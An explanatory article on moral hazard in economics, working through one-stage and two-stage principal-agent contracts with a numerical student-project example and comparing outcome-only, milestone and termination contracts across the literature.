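# Moral hazard with sequential actions and intermediate outcomes

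## How does a contract motivate work that cannot be observed?

Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, but cannot observe the agent's actions and so cannot base pay on them. Examples include shareholders and managers, landlords and tenant farmers, and insurers and drivers. The principal sees a result, which depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. Contract theorists work out which payments, tied to which results, induce the effort at the lowest cost.

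The problem dates back at least to Adam Smith, who did not expect company directors to guard other people's money as closely as their own. He is quoted in *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize in economics for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström. James Mirrlees obtained formal results in 1975, and Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) formulated the problem in a way that later work has largely kept.

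Many jobs come in stages. In the sequential version of the problem, the agent acts twice, and an intermediate outcome, such as a review or a prototype, comes between the two actions. This section covers the one-stage case first because the last stage of a longer job, taken by itself, is a one-stage problem.

### The one-stage model

The principal first offers a contract that lists a payment for each outcome that she can observe and a court can verify. If the agent accepts, he picks an action from a known list. Each action has a cost to him and gives each outcome a certain probability. Chance then determines the outcome, and the principal collects the reward from it and pays the agent the sum in the contract. She knows his options, their costs and the probabilities that go with them, but she cannot see which action he takes.

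Unobserved effort is hard to motivate only when results depend partly on luck and the agent's aims differ from the principal's. If each level of effort always led to its own distinct result, the principal could infer the effort from the result and pay accordingly (Laffont and Martimort 2001, *The Theory of Incentives I*). If the agent shared the principal's aims, no incentive would be needed.

A contract that induces a particular action must meet two conditions. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the intended action as by taking any other. The participation constraint requires that he do at least as well by accepting the contract as by rejecting it and taking his outside option, which the simplest models value at zero. Many models add limited liability, which means that payments to the agent cannot be negative, so the principal can withhold a bonus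 but cannot impose a fine. The agent's rent is what he expects to receive beyond the cost of his effort and the value of his outside option. Until the last part of this section, both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average amount of money they receive and not its spread.

### A worked example: the student's project

In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) describe a teacher who assigns a programming project to a student. A working program is worth 5 to the teacher, and a failed one is worth nothing. Suppose the student has already failed a mid-term review. He can now make an effort, which costs him 2 and gives the program a 0.8 chance of working, or do nothing, which costs him nothing and gives it a 0.1 chance.

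If the teacher could watch the student, she would promise him 2 for effort and nothing otherwise, which Holmstrom calls a forcing contract. Effort yields 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average and costs 2, leaving a surplus of 2, while idleness leaves only 0.5. So the student should work, and the teacher, who pays him exactly his cost, keeps the whole 2. This is the first best, the result the parties could reach if actions were observable and they could write them into the contract.

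If the teacher cannot observe whether the student works, a flat payment of 2 fails, because the student can take the money and do nothing. The teacher has to pay for success. With a bonus *b* for a working program, the student expects 0.8*b* − 2 if he works and 0.1*b* if he does not. He works only if 0.7*b* is at least 2, so the smallest sufficient bonus is 2/0.7 ≈ 2.857. At exactly this bonus he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he then does what the teacher prefers. A slightly larger bonus would make him strictly prefer to work. Paying for failure would weaken his incentive, since failure is far more likely when he is idle.

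The teacher therefore expects to pay 0.8 × 2.857 = 2.286, and her profit is 4 − 2.286 = 1.714. This is more than the 0.5 she would make by offering nothing and letting him idle, but 0.286 less than the first-best profit of 2, and that difference is the student's rent.

The rent has a plain source. An idle student still wins the bonus one time in ten, and 0.1 × 2.857 is 0.286. He can have that much for no work at all, so a contract that gets him to work has to leave him at least as much. In general, let effort cost *c*, and let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of success without and with effort. The smallest bonus is c/(p₁ − p₀), the expected payment is p₁ times that, and subtracting the cost of effort gives

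rent = c × p₀/(p₁ − p₀).

If success were impossible without effort, p₀ and the rent would both be zero. The rent rises with p₀ because an agent who makes no effort wins the bonus more often, and because the bonus has to be larger when effort makes less difference to the chance of success.

The student's rent is a transfer from the teacher. He still works, and their combined surplus is still 2. But the rent can also lead the principal to give up on effort that would raise the total surplus. If the chance of success without effort were 0.3 instead of 0.1, effort would still yield the larger surplus, 2 against 1.5, but the necessary bonus would be 4 and the expected payment 3.2, leaving the teacher a profit of only 0.8. She would do better to pay nothing and collect 1.5. Laffont and Martimort prove that the principal gains from inducing effort only when the increase in expected reward covers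 p₁c/(p₁ − p₀), not merely *c*. When the increase lies between these two figures, the principal does not induce effort, even though it would raise the total surplus.

### Finding the cheapest payments

A problem with two actions and two outcomes can be solved with a line of algebra. For larger problems, the standard method has two steps. The principal first finds, for each action the agent could take, the payments that induce it at the lowest expected cost. She then chooses the action with the highest expected reward net of that cost. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that if the agent's utility is separable in action and payment, the first step is a convex programming problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

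When the agent is risk-neutral the problem is simpler still. It becomes a linear program, in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown payments. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, write it out. Let p(j|a) be the probability of outcome *j* under action *a*, c(a) the cost of the action, and t(j) the payment for the outcome. To induce action *a*:

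minimise Σⱼ p(j|a) t(j)

subject to Σⱼ p(j|a) t(j) − c(a) ≥ Σⱼ p(j|a′) t(j) − c(a′) for every other action a′,

and t(j) ≥ 0 for every outcome *j*.

The first line is the expected payment, the second is the incentive constraint, with one inequality for each alternative action, and the third is limited liability. The program omits the participation constraint because the other two constraints imply it when inaction has zero cost. Limited liability rules out negative payments, so an idle agent gets at least zero, and the incentive constraint gives a working agent at least as much.

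Dütting and colleagues use a running example with three actions in their survey. Doing nothing is free and yields an outcome worth 0. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and yields an outcome worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs him 2 and yields the outcome worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the one worth 1 otherwise. For each action, the principal finds the contract that induces it at the lowest expected payment, then compares her profits. If she induces idleness, she pays nothing and earns nothing. She can induce moderate effort by paying 1 whenever the outcome is worth 1 or 7, which leaves her 4 − 1 = 3. The agent gets no rent, because he is paid nothing if he is idle. To induce high effort, she must pay 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. Her expected payment is then 2.5 and her profit is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so she should offer this contract. The agent's rent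 is 0.5, which is what he could get from moderate effort under the same contract.

No set of payments can get the agent to take an action if he could randomize among other actions and produce the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, because the principal could not distinguish the two from the outcomes she observes. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that some set of payments can induce any other action.

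### Which outcome should carry the pay

Suppose again that there are two actions, effort and idleness, but many possible outcomes. In the solution to the linear program, the principal pays for only one outcome.

Let p₁(j) be the probability of outcome *j* when the agent works and p₀(j) its probability when he is idle. Promising him one unit of money for outcome *j* costs the principal p₁(j) on average when he works, and it increases his gain from working by p₁(j) − p₀(j). Her expected cost per unit of incentive is therefore p₁(j)/(p₁(j) − p₀(j)). This cost depends only on the likelihood ratio p₁(j)/p₀(j), which measures how much more probable the outcome is with effort than without, and it falls as the ratio rises. To provide a fixed amount of incentive at the lowest expected cost, the principal promises money only for the outcome with the highest ratio.

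For the student, success has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and failure one of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Now let the teacher distinguish a polished program from one that merely works, although both are worth 5 to her. Say that effort leads to a polished program with probability 0.5 and a merely working one with probability 0.3, while for an idle student the figures are 0.02 and 0.08. The ratios are 25 and 3.75. The teacher should pay only for polish: a bonus of 2/0.48 = 4.167, which costs her 2.083 on average and cuts the rent from 0.286 to 0.083. She gains from the distinction even though polish has no value to her. (A general result on which signals deserve a place in a contract, the informativeness principle, bears directly on intermediate outcomes and belongs with them.)

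The principal thus pays as if she were inferring from the outcome whether the agent had worked. *The Theory of Contracts* (Hart and Holmstrom, 1986) explains that she has nothing to infer, because she designed the contract and knows the agent's preferences, and so knows what he will do. The likelihood ratio matters because the agent compares the odds of reward under each action before he chooses one.

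Pay therefore need not rise with the value of the result. Laffont and Martimort give a case with three outcomes: bad, middling and good. Effort makes them equally likely, while idleness gives them probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The bad and good outcomes are each twice as likely with effort as without, so a bonus for the bad one motivates work as cheaply as a bonus for the good one, and any payment for the middling one weakens the incentive to work. Few real contracts look like this, partly because an agent who earns more for a worse result has a motive to spoil a better one. Economists often exclude such cases by assuming that the likelihood ratio rises with the outcome, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. This convenient assumption is stronger than it looks, because effort can raise the chance of reaching every outcome level above the lowest without the property holding.

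The single-outcome rule also assumes that there is only one alternative action to deter. When there are several, the cheapest contract may have to pay for several outcomes, and Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts are then often hard to understand and sensitive to small errors in the probabilities.

### Selling the project to the agent

If the student had some money and did not mind risk, the teacher could solve her whole problem by selling him the project. He would pay her 2 at the start and keep the full 5 if the program worked. He would expect 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 with effort and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 without it, so he would be willing to buy the project and then work on it. The teacher would get her first-best payoff of 2 without needing to know what he did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this as a franchise contract.

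Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that observing the action adds nothing of value when the agent is risk-neutral. Any contract, even one that pays for the action directly, can be replaced by one in which the agent pays the principal a fixed sum regardless of the outcome and keeps everything else. The sum is set to what the principal expected to keep under the original contract. She is no worse off, because she now gets for certain what she used to get on average. The agent is no worse off either, because he can repeat his old action and expect the same income as before.

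The student's rent can be removed without an outright sale. By the formulas in Laffont and Martimort, a fine of 0.286 for failure and a bonus of 2.571 for success are enough, because the gap between them is still 2.857 and the expected payment is exactly 2. The fine equals the rent it removes. An agent who can pay only part of the fine gives up only that part of his rent, so a student who could lose at most 0.1 would keep 0.186.

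Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* studies a risk-neutral agent whose penalty is capped, and shows that the cap changes the principal's best strategy. Such limits are common in practice. For example, a manager who cannot afford a large enough stake in a project may find no investor for it, however good the project is.

The other obstacle is that the agent may dislike risk. In the first best, a risk-neutral principal would then pay him a fixed wage and bear all the risk herself, but when his effort cannot be observed, a fixed wage gives him no reason to work. His pay has to vary with the outcome, and he will accept such pay only if it is higher on average. Fines are possible here, so the principal can hold him to his outside option and he earns no rent. What she pays above the cost of his effort compensates him for risk that she could have borne without being worse off, and unlike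 a rent, it makes neither of them better off. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, note that limited liability and risk aversion play the same role in the theory, since either is enough to rule out selling the project to the agent. But they lead to different contracts, and the difference grows when the agent acts twice.

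## How is the two-stage model set up?

The one-stage example began after the student had failed his mid-term review. The two-stage model begins earlier, when he decides whether to prepare for it. The result of the review affects how much work remains and how likely that work is to succeed. The teacher sees the result too, so she can base his pay on both the result and the finished program.

### Actions, outcomes and rewards

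In the model of Zhang and Fang, the agent first takes an initial action *i*, which costs him cᵢ and leads to intermediate outcome *s* with probability Fᵢₛ. He then takes a final action *j*, which costs him cⱼˢ and leads to final outcome *m* with probability Fⱼₘˢ. The costs and effects of the final actions can depend on *s*, hence the superscript. The principal receives a reward rₘ that depends only on the final outcome, so an intermediate outcome matters to her only for what can follow it.

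Events take place in this order:

1. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses it.
2. The agent takes an initial action and bears its cost.
3. Chance determines the intermediate outcome, and both parties see it.
4. The agent takes a final action and bears its cost.
5. Chance determines the final outcome. The principal collects her reward and pays the agent what the contract promises.

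As in the one-stage model, the principal knows all the costs and probabilities but cannot observe either action, both parties are risk-neutral, and payments cannot be negative. Both parties keep to the contract until the end. Because the agent can choose to do nothing in either stage, at no cost, the participation constraint again holds automatically, and he never gains by walking away after a bad intermediate outcome.

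The probabilities of the final outcomes depend on the intermediate outcome and the final action, but not on the initial action. A student who fails the review despite preparing is in the same position as one who fails because he did nothing. This assumption makes the model much easier to solve, and some of the other models drop it.

In full, the student's project looks like this:

| When | Action | Cost to the student | Result |
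|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | Effort | 1.8 | Pass with probability 0.9 |
| | Nothing | 0 | Certain fail |
| After a pass | Effort | 1 | Program certain to work |
| | Nothing | 0 | Program certain to work |
| After a fail | Effort | 2 | Program works with probability 0.8 |
| | Nothing | 0 | Program works with probability 0.1 |

The last two rows are the one-stage example, and a working program is again worth 5 to the teacher.

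A plan for the agent, which Zhang and Fang call an action profile, consists of an initial action and one final action for each intermediate outcome that might occur. The expected surplus from a plan is

Σₛ Fᵢₛ (Σₘ Fⱼₘˢ rₘ − cⱼˢ) − cᵢ,

where *j* stands for the final action that the plan prescribes at *s*. To find the best plan for the student's project, start at the end. After a pass, further effort is a waste, and doing nothing yields the full 5. After a fail, effort is better than idleness and yields a surplus of 2, as in the one-stage example. If the student prepares for the review and then does the better thing in each case, the expected surplus is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 − 1.8 = 2.9. If he does not prepare, he is sure to fail the review and the most that can follow is 2. So the first best is 2.9.

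### Four kinds of contract

An outcome-only contract sets a payment tₘ for each final outcome, regardless of the intermediate outcome. Zhang and Fang call it the standard contract because a principal who saw only the final outcome could offer only this kind.

An additive contract, also called a pay-halfway contract, also includes a milestone payment zₛ for reaching intermediate outcome *s*. An agent who passes through *s* and ends at *m* receives zₛ + tₘ. He keeps the milestone payment whatever happens next, so it cannot affect his final action. The bonus for a working program is the same after a pass as after a fail. For instance, the teacher might pay 2 for a pass and 0.1 for a working program, which would earn her 2.659.

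A termination contract (called "terminate-halfway" in the paper) pays only for final outcomes and lists intermediate outcomes at which the project stops. If one of these occurs, the principal gets no reward, and the agent, who has already borne the cost of his initial action, gets no pay.

A fully contingent contract sets a separate payment tₛₘ for each combination of intermediate and final outcomes. The teacher could then offer different bonuses for a working program depending on whether it followed a pass or a fail.

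Zhang and Fang compare the outcome-only, additive and termination contracts. They leave out the fully contingent contract, which includes the first two as special cases. It is outcome-only if tₛₘ equals tₘ for every *s*, and additive if tₛₘ equals zₛ + tₘ. The best fully contingent contract therefore earns the principal at least as much as the best contract of either kind. Termination changes the project as well as the pay. Under a fully contingent contract, the principal can pay nothing after a bad intermediate outcome, but the project continues and she collects any reward the unpaid agent produces.

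Most economic models of two-stage work start from the fully contingent contract. In *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions* (Schmitz, 2005), the principal can set four wages, one for each combination of success and failure in the two stages. *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design* (Chen and Chiu, 2011) uses the term "milestone contract" for a contract that is also fully contingent, with a wage and a bonus for each result of an interim review.

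A risk-neutral agent who does not discount the future is indifferent to the date of payment. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2011), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, show that the principal in their two-period model would gain nothing from being able to take back a payment made halfway if the project later fails, and that she could just as well make all payments at the end.

### Working backwards

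The agent faces a decision problem with two steps, and he solves it from the end, a method that economists call backward induction. Suppose he has reached intermediate outcome *s*. Any milestone payment is already his, so he picks the final action with the largest value of

Σₘ Fⱼₘˢ tₘ − cⱼˢ.

Call this largest value Uˢ. It is his continuation utility at *s*, meaning what he expects to gain from the rest of the contract. Under a fully contingent contract, tₛₘ takes the place of tₘ. Knowing Uˢ for every *s*, he goes back to the start and picks the initial action with the largest value of

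Σₛ Fᵢₛ (Uˢ + zₛ) − cᵢ.

Under a termination contract, the sum leaves out the intermediate outcomes at which the project stops.

The second formula has the same form as the agent's problem in the one-stage model, with the intermediate outcomes in place of the final outcomes and Uˢ + zₛ in place of the payment. To motivate initial effort, the principal must make the intermediate outcomes that this effort brings about worth more to the agent than the others. The principal can do this with a milestone payment or by giving the agent better prospects in the second stage, which the principal may have to pay for anyway to motivate the final action.

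Backward induction also reduces the number of incentive constraints. The student has two options before the review, two after a pass and two after a fail, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. To get him to follow a given plan, the teacher needs to satisfy only three inequalities, rather than one for each of the seven other plans. The prescribed action must be at least as good as its alternative before the review, after a pass and after a fail. These three are enough because, if the final actions are optimal in both cases, the student can gain from a different plan only by changing his initial action.

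### The best outcome-only contract for the student

Let the teacher promise a bonus *b* for a working program, pay nothing for a failed one, as before, and ignore the review.

After a pass, the student does nothing more and collects *b*. After a fail, he faces the one-stage problem and works only if *b* is at least 2.857. His continuation utility after a fail is therefore 0.1*b* if *b* is below 2.857 and 0.8*b* − 2 otherwise.

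Preparing for the review raises his chance of passing from 0 to 0.9 and costs him 1.8. He therefore prepares if his continuation utility is at least 1.8/0.9 = 2 higher after a pass than after a fail. If the bonus *b* is below 2.857, the difference is *b* − 0.1*b* = 0.9*b*, which reaches 2 when *b* = 20/9 ≈ 2.222. If the bonus is larger, the difference is *b* − (0.8*b* − 2) = 2 + 0.2*b*, which always exceeds 2.

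So as the bonus rises from zero, the student at first does nothing, then prepares for the review, and finally also works after a fail. No bonus makes him skip the preparation and work only after a fail, because any bonus large enough to make him work then also makes him prepare. The teacher has three plans to choose from:

| The student's effort | Smallest bonus | Chance of success | Surplus | Student's rent | Teacher's profit |
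|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Before the review only | 2.222 | 0.91 | 2.75 | 0.22 | 2.53 |
| Before the review and after a fail | 2.857 | 0.98 | 2.90 | 0.80 | 2.10 |

The bonus of 20/9 gives her the highest profit. The program then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so her profit is 0.91 × (5 − 20/9) ≈ 2.53, as Zhang and Fang report.

She could reach the full surplus of 2.9 by raising the bonus to 2.857, but she would be worse off, because the surplus would grow by 0.15 and the student's rent by 0.58. He needs the larger bonus only after a fail, which happens one time in ten. An outcome-only contract pays it for every working program, including those that follow a pass, when he has nothing left to do.

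The teacher's profit of 2.53 is about 0.37 below the first best. Of this, 0.15 is surplus lost because the student gives up after a fail. The other 0.22 is his rent, which again equals what he could expect for doing nothing, 0.1 × 2.222.

### How the models differ

Economists have studied many versions of the two-stage problem, and their results often conflict until one looks at the assumptions.

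In some models, revenue comes only at the end. In Schmitz's 2005 paper, the first stage might be basic research that yields a new tool, and the second a search for a product to sell. In other models, each stage earns its own revenue, as in Ohlendorf and Schmitz's paper and Schmitz's *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (2012). The principal may then want effort in the first stage even if it does not help the second.

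The first-stage result can also change the effect of second-stage effort in different ways. For the student, a pass raises the chance of success to 1 and makes further effort pointless. In the 2005 model, success in the first stage instead makes effort in the second more effective. Chen and Chiu assume the same and call the efforts complementary. By their definition the student's two efforts are substitutes, and in the terms of Schmitz's 2012 paper, which allows for both cases, the student's tasks are conflicting. The agent's rent is larger where effort has less effect on the result. The student can earn a rent for second-stage effort only after a fail, whereas an agent with complementary tasks can earn one after either result, and a larger one after a failure. Conclusions from the student's project therefore may not hold for projects in which early success makes later effort more effective.

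Other models have no technical link between the periods. Ohlendorf and Schmitz make the chance of success in each period depend only on that period's effort, so if second-period pay or effort depends on the first result, it must be because of incentives. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002), in *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, also keep the periods independent. Their principal cares about the agent's expected effort, which here equals the expected number of successes. *Midterm Review* (2026) replaces pass and fail with a continuous score. Output grows at a rate that depends on effort, with random fluctuations, and the principal chooses both the review date and the pay, which has an upper limit.

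In all these models, the initial action affects the second stage only through the intermediate outcome, if at all. Mukoyama and Şahin (2004), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Persistence*, let it affect the second stage directly. One of their examples is a worker in training, whose effort makes him more productive later whether or not his early output is good. Two workers with the same early output can then face different odds in the second period, and only the worker knows his own odds. A worker who shirked in training may also want to choose a different effort afterwards, so the shortcut with three constraints no longer works. Mukoyama and Şahin start with all seven constraints and can drop only one, which follows from two of the others.

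Lukas (2023), in *On interim performance evaluations and interdependent period outcomes*, uses this distinction to sort earlier work and describes the link through the outcome as new. But Schmitz's 2005 model already had it, as did the 2011 version of Chen and Chiu's model, although Lukas places their 2013 version among the models in which effort acts directly.

Models also differ in who sees the intermediate outcome. Zhang and Fang let both parties see it. In Chen and Chiu's model, neither sees it unless the principal holds a review. Their example is bugs in unfinished software. In the model of Lizzeri and colleagues, the principal always sees it, and the agent learns it only if she tells him. The second stage matters in its own right only if something becomes visible halfway. Georgiadis points out in the lecture notes *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems* that if several actions add up to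 a single output at the end, the problem is the same as a one-stage problem in which the agent chooses their total.

Finally, the agent may be risk-averse. Mukoyama and Şahin build on William Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985), in which such an agent works for two periods and effort in the first does not affect output in the second. These models have no limited liability, so the participation constraint no longer holds automatically and determines how much the principal must pay. The timing of pay also matters, because the agent cannot borrow or save and prefers steady consumption across the two periods.

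| Model | Revenue from the first stage | First outcome changes the second stage | First action also acts directly | Who sees the intermediate outcome | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Fang | No | Yes | No | Both | Risk-neutral |
| Schmitz (2005) | No | Yes, success makes effort more effective | No | Both | Risk-neutral |
| Chen and Chiu | No | Yes, success makes effort more effective | No | Neither, without a review | Risk-neutral |
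| Schmitz (2012) | Yes | Yes, in either direction | No | Both | Risk-neutral |
| Lukas | Yes | Yes, in either direction | No | Neither, without a review | Risk-neutral |
| Ohlendorf and Schmitz | Yes | No | No | Both | Risk-neutral |
| Lizzeri and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Principal, and the agent if told | Risk-neutral |
| Rogerson | Yes | No | No | Both | Risk-averse |
| Mukoyama and Şahin | Yes | No | Yes | Both | Risk-averse |

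*Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) belongs to a separate line of work with a similar name but a different structure. In its model, the agent tries one action after another, sees each result, and stops when he likes. He then chooses one result to deliver, and the principal pays only for that one. The agent can fall back on earlier results, whereas the student's review result determines what the student can still achieve.

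## When does it help to reward the intermediate outcome?

The best contract that depends only on the final outcome earns the teacher 2.53, while the project could yield a surplus of 2.9. Because she knows how the review went, she can do better by making the student's pay depend on it. How much a principal gains from such a signal depends on what it reveals about the agent's actions.

### The informativeness principle

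According to the informativeness principle, a contract should use a signal if and only if the signal contains information about the agent's action that the other observed results lack. Holmstrom proved this in 1979 for an agent who dislikes risk. Let *x* be the result on which pay already depends, *y* the additional signal and *a* the action. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

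f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

The action appears only in the second factor, and *y* only in the first. This makes *x* a sufficient statistic for the action, which means that anyone who knows *x* can ignore *y* when estimating the action.

If the probability does not split in this way, then for a given *x*, harder work makes some values of *y* relatively more likely. The principal can raise pay slightly for those values and cut it slightly for the others, keeping the agent's expected utility at that *x* the same. This gives the agent a stronger reason to work. It also exposes him to more risk, but for a small enough change the harm from the risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. Even a very noisy signal is therefore worth using if it is free. If the probability does split, varying pay with *y* only adds risk, which a risk-averse agent dislikes, without strengthening his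 reason to work.

A signal can also be useful because it changes what the principal can infer about effort from the main result. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can also stop because of a part he does not control. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control.

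*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result on moral hazard, and that some have judged chief executives' pay by whether it leaves out informative signals. But the principle does not fully hold for agents who cannot be fined. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) point out in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that an informative signal may be worthless if the agent's pay is already zero, because the principal cannot cut it further.

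For example, suppose the student has failed the review and the teacher can tell a near miss from a hopeless program. With effort, the probability of a near miss is 0.15 and that of a hopeless program is 0.05. Without effort, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The distinction is highly informative, since a hopeless program is sixteen times as likely without effort. But the teacher already pays nothing for either kind of failure. Effort makes a near miss only 1.5 times as likely, while it makes a working program 8 times as likely, so she still does best to pay only for a working program.

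Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, gives an exact criterion for comparing two performance measures when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Under each measure, the principal can create certain patterns of expected payments across the underlying results using only nonnegative payments. One measure is at least as cheap as another for every target action and every cost function if and only if it allows every pattern the other allows. By this criterion, seeing the intermediate outcome as well as the final one never makes a given plan more expensive to induce.

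### Paying for a pass

In the two-stage model, the probability that the agent reaches intermediate outcome *s* and then final outcome *m* is Fᵢₛ × Fⱼₘˢ. Only the first factor depends on the initial action *i*, and it does not involve *m*. This is Holmstrom's condition, with *s* as the sufficient statistic. Once the principal knows the intermediate outcome, she learns nothing more about the initial action from the final outcome. (This would change if the initial action also affected the final outcome other than through *s*.) To motivate the initial action alone, she can therefore pay for the intermediate outcome and ignore the final one.

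The student passes the review with probability 0.9 if he prepares and never passes if he does not. A working program is weaker evidence of preparation, because the program works with probability 0.91 if he prepares and 0.1 if he does not. So suppose the teacher pays 2 for a pass and nothing for a working program. The student expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from preparing, which equals his cost. He prepares and then does nothing more, whatever the result of the review. The program works with probability 0.91, and the teacher's profit is 4.55 − 1.8 = 2.75.

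Under the best outcome-only contract, the student followed the same plan and earned a rent of 0.22. The milestone payment eliminates this rent, since a student who does not prepare now gets nothing. The teacher still does not get the 0.15 of surplus that the student would add by working after a fail. To get it with an additive contract, she would again need the bonus of 2.857, which would leave her only 2.10. The best additive contract therefore earns her 2.75.

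The teacher earns less, 2.659, under Zhang and Fang's illustrative contract, because the extra 0.1 it pays for a working program costs the teacher 0.091 on average and does not change what the student does.

### Milestone payment or deferred reward

The teacher could also promise the 2 only for a pass followed by a working program. This makes no difference to the student, because a program always works after a pass. More generally, suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good intermediate outcome. When he reaches that outcome, a reward of 1.25 for final success is worth 1 to him and costs the principal 1 on average, the same as a milestone payment of 1. Both rewards therefore give him the same incentive to take the right initial action.

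Chen and Chiu prove this equivalence for their model, in which the review reveals the exact quality of the unfinished product. They also show that deferral can be strictly better, because a deferred reward, unlike a milestone payment, also gives the agent a reason to work in the second stage. For any plan, therefore, at least one of the cheapest contracts includes no milestone payments.

A noisy review strengthens the case for deferral. Suppose the student is either on track or behind after the first stage, with the same probabilities and consequences as a pass and a fail had before, but the mark he gets in the review is wrong one time in ten. Without preparation he is certain to be behind, yet he still gets a pass mark with probability 0.1. The teacher wants him to prepare and can attach the reward to the mark, to the program or to both:

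| Reward for | Probability if he prepares | Probability if he does not | Smallest reward | Expected pay | Teacher's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 0.82 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| Working program | 0.91 | 0.10 | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.53 |
| Pass mark and working program | 0.811 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 1.82 | 2.73 |

The milestone payment is now slightly worse than ignoring the review. The deferred reward still earns almost as much as with a perfect review, because an unprepared student collects it only if the mark is wrong and his program works anyway. The mark is no longer a sufficient statistic for preparation, so the final outcome again adds evidence about the first stage.

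Chen and Chiu derive the comparison in general. Let *q* be the probability that the review is right, and let *g* and *b* be the chances of final success after a good and a bad first stage. For each unit of incentive in the first stage, noise adds an expected cost proportional to

(1 − q)/(2q − 1) with a milestone payment, and

(1 − q)/(qg/b − (1 − q)) with a deferred reward.

The second expression is smaller whenever *g* exceeds *b* and the review makes mistakes. If the review is no better than a coin toss, a milestone payment gives the agent no reason to work in the first stage, but the deferred reward still gives one, because good early work makes final success more likely.

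### How much can milestone payments add?

Zhang and Fang compare additive with outcome-only contracts in several special cases. In the first, each final outcome can follow only one intermediate outcome. For instance, the first stage might determine which of two materials the agent has to work with, and the finished product shows which one he used. Milestone payments don't help in this case, because the principal can move the payment for reaching *s* into the pay for every final outcome that can follow *s*. This raises the value of all final actions at *s* equally, so the agent's choice there stays the same. Each intermediate outcome is worth as much to him as before, so his initial action and the expected payment also stay the same. This argument doesn't apply to the student's project, because a working program can follow either a pass or a fail.

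Zhang and Fang bound the possible gain in the general case. With S intermediate outcomes, N₁ initial actions and N₂ final actions at each intermediate outcome, the first-best surplus is at most on the order of S × N₁ × N₂ times the best profit from an outcome-only contract. No contract can earn the principal more than the first-best surplus, so the same limit applies to contracts with milestone payments.

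The proof uses linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share α of the reward. As α rises from 0 to 1, he switches to plans with higher expected rewards. At the share where he switches from a plan with expected reward R and cost c to one with R′ and c′, he is indifferent, so αR − c = αR′ − c′. The surplus therefore rises by (1 − α)(R′ − R), which is at most (1 − α)R′, the principal's profit from the new plan at that share. Summing over the switches shows that the surplus is at most the number of plans he goes through times the best linear profit.

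In the student's project, the surplus of 2.9 builds up in steps of 0.5, 2.25 and 0.15, and the corresponding profits are 0.50, 2.53 and 2.10. Each step is no larger than its profit, so the surplus is at most three times the largest profit, 2.53. Zhang and Fang get the general bound by counting how often the agent changes his actions. He changes his final action at most N₂ times at each of the S intermediate outcomes, and between one such change and the next he changes his initial action at most N₁ times.

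A gain of this size requires an extreme example. Zhang and Fang construct one in which each initial action leads to its own intermediate outcome with certainty, so the principal can infer the action from the outcome. In a small version, the agent has two initial actions, one free and one costly. After the free action, the agent can choose between two costly final actions or do nothing, which yields nothing. After the costly action, no more effort is necessary.

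| Plan | Cost | Expected reward | Surplus | Best outcome-only profit from this plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free start, cheaper final action | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Free start, dearer final action | 110 | 112 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Costly start | 1,110 | 1,113 | 3 | 1.11 |

If the principal offers a milestone payment of 1,110 for the result of the costly start, the agent chooses the plan with that start and she keeps the whole surplus of 3. Without the milestone payment, she has to raise the pay for success, which also makes the plans with a free start more attractive. Moving from the second plan to the third adds 1,001 to the reward and 1,000 to the cost, so she must give the agent 1,000/1,001 of the reward to get him to switch.

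A longer list of plans, in which each step costs ten times as much as the one before and adds 1 to the surplus, can make the gap arbitrarily large. The outcome-only profit stays near 1, while the additive contract earns the full surplus of N₁N₂ + 1. (The paper numbers the steps from N₂ + 1, which would let an outcome-only contract earn N₂ + 1 from the first step. The stated result follows if the numbering starts at 1.) No larger order of gain is possible when initial actions determine intermediate outcomes, because Zhang and Fang show that the surplus is then at most of order N₁N₂ times the outcome-only profit.

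### Large savings in pay, small gains in profit

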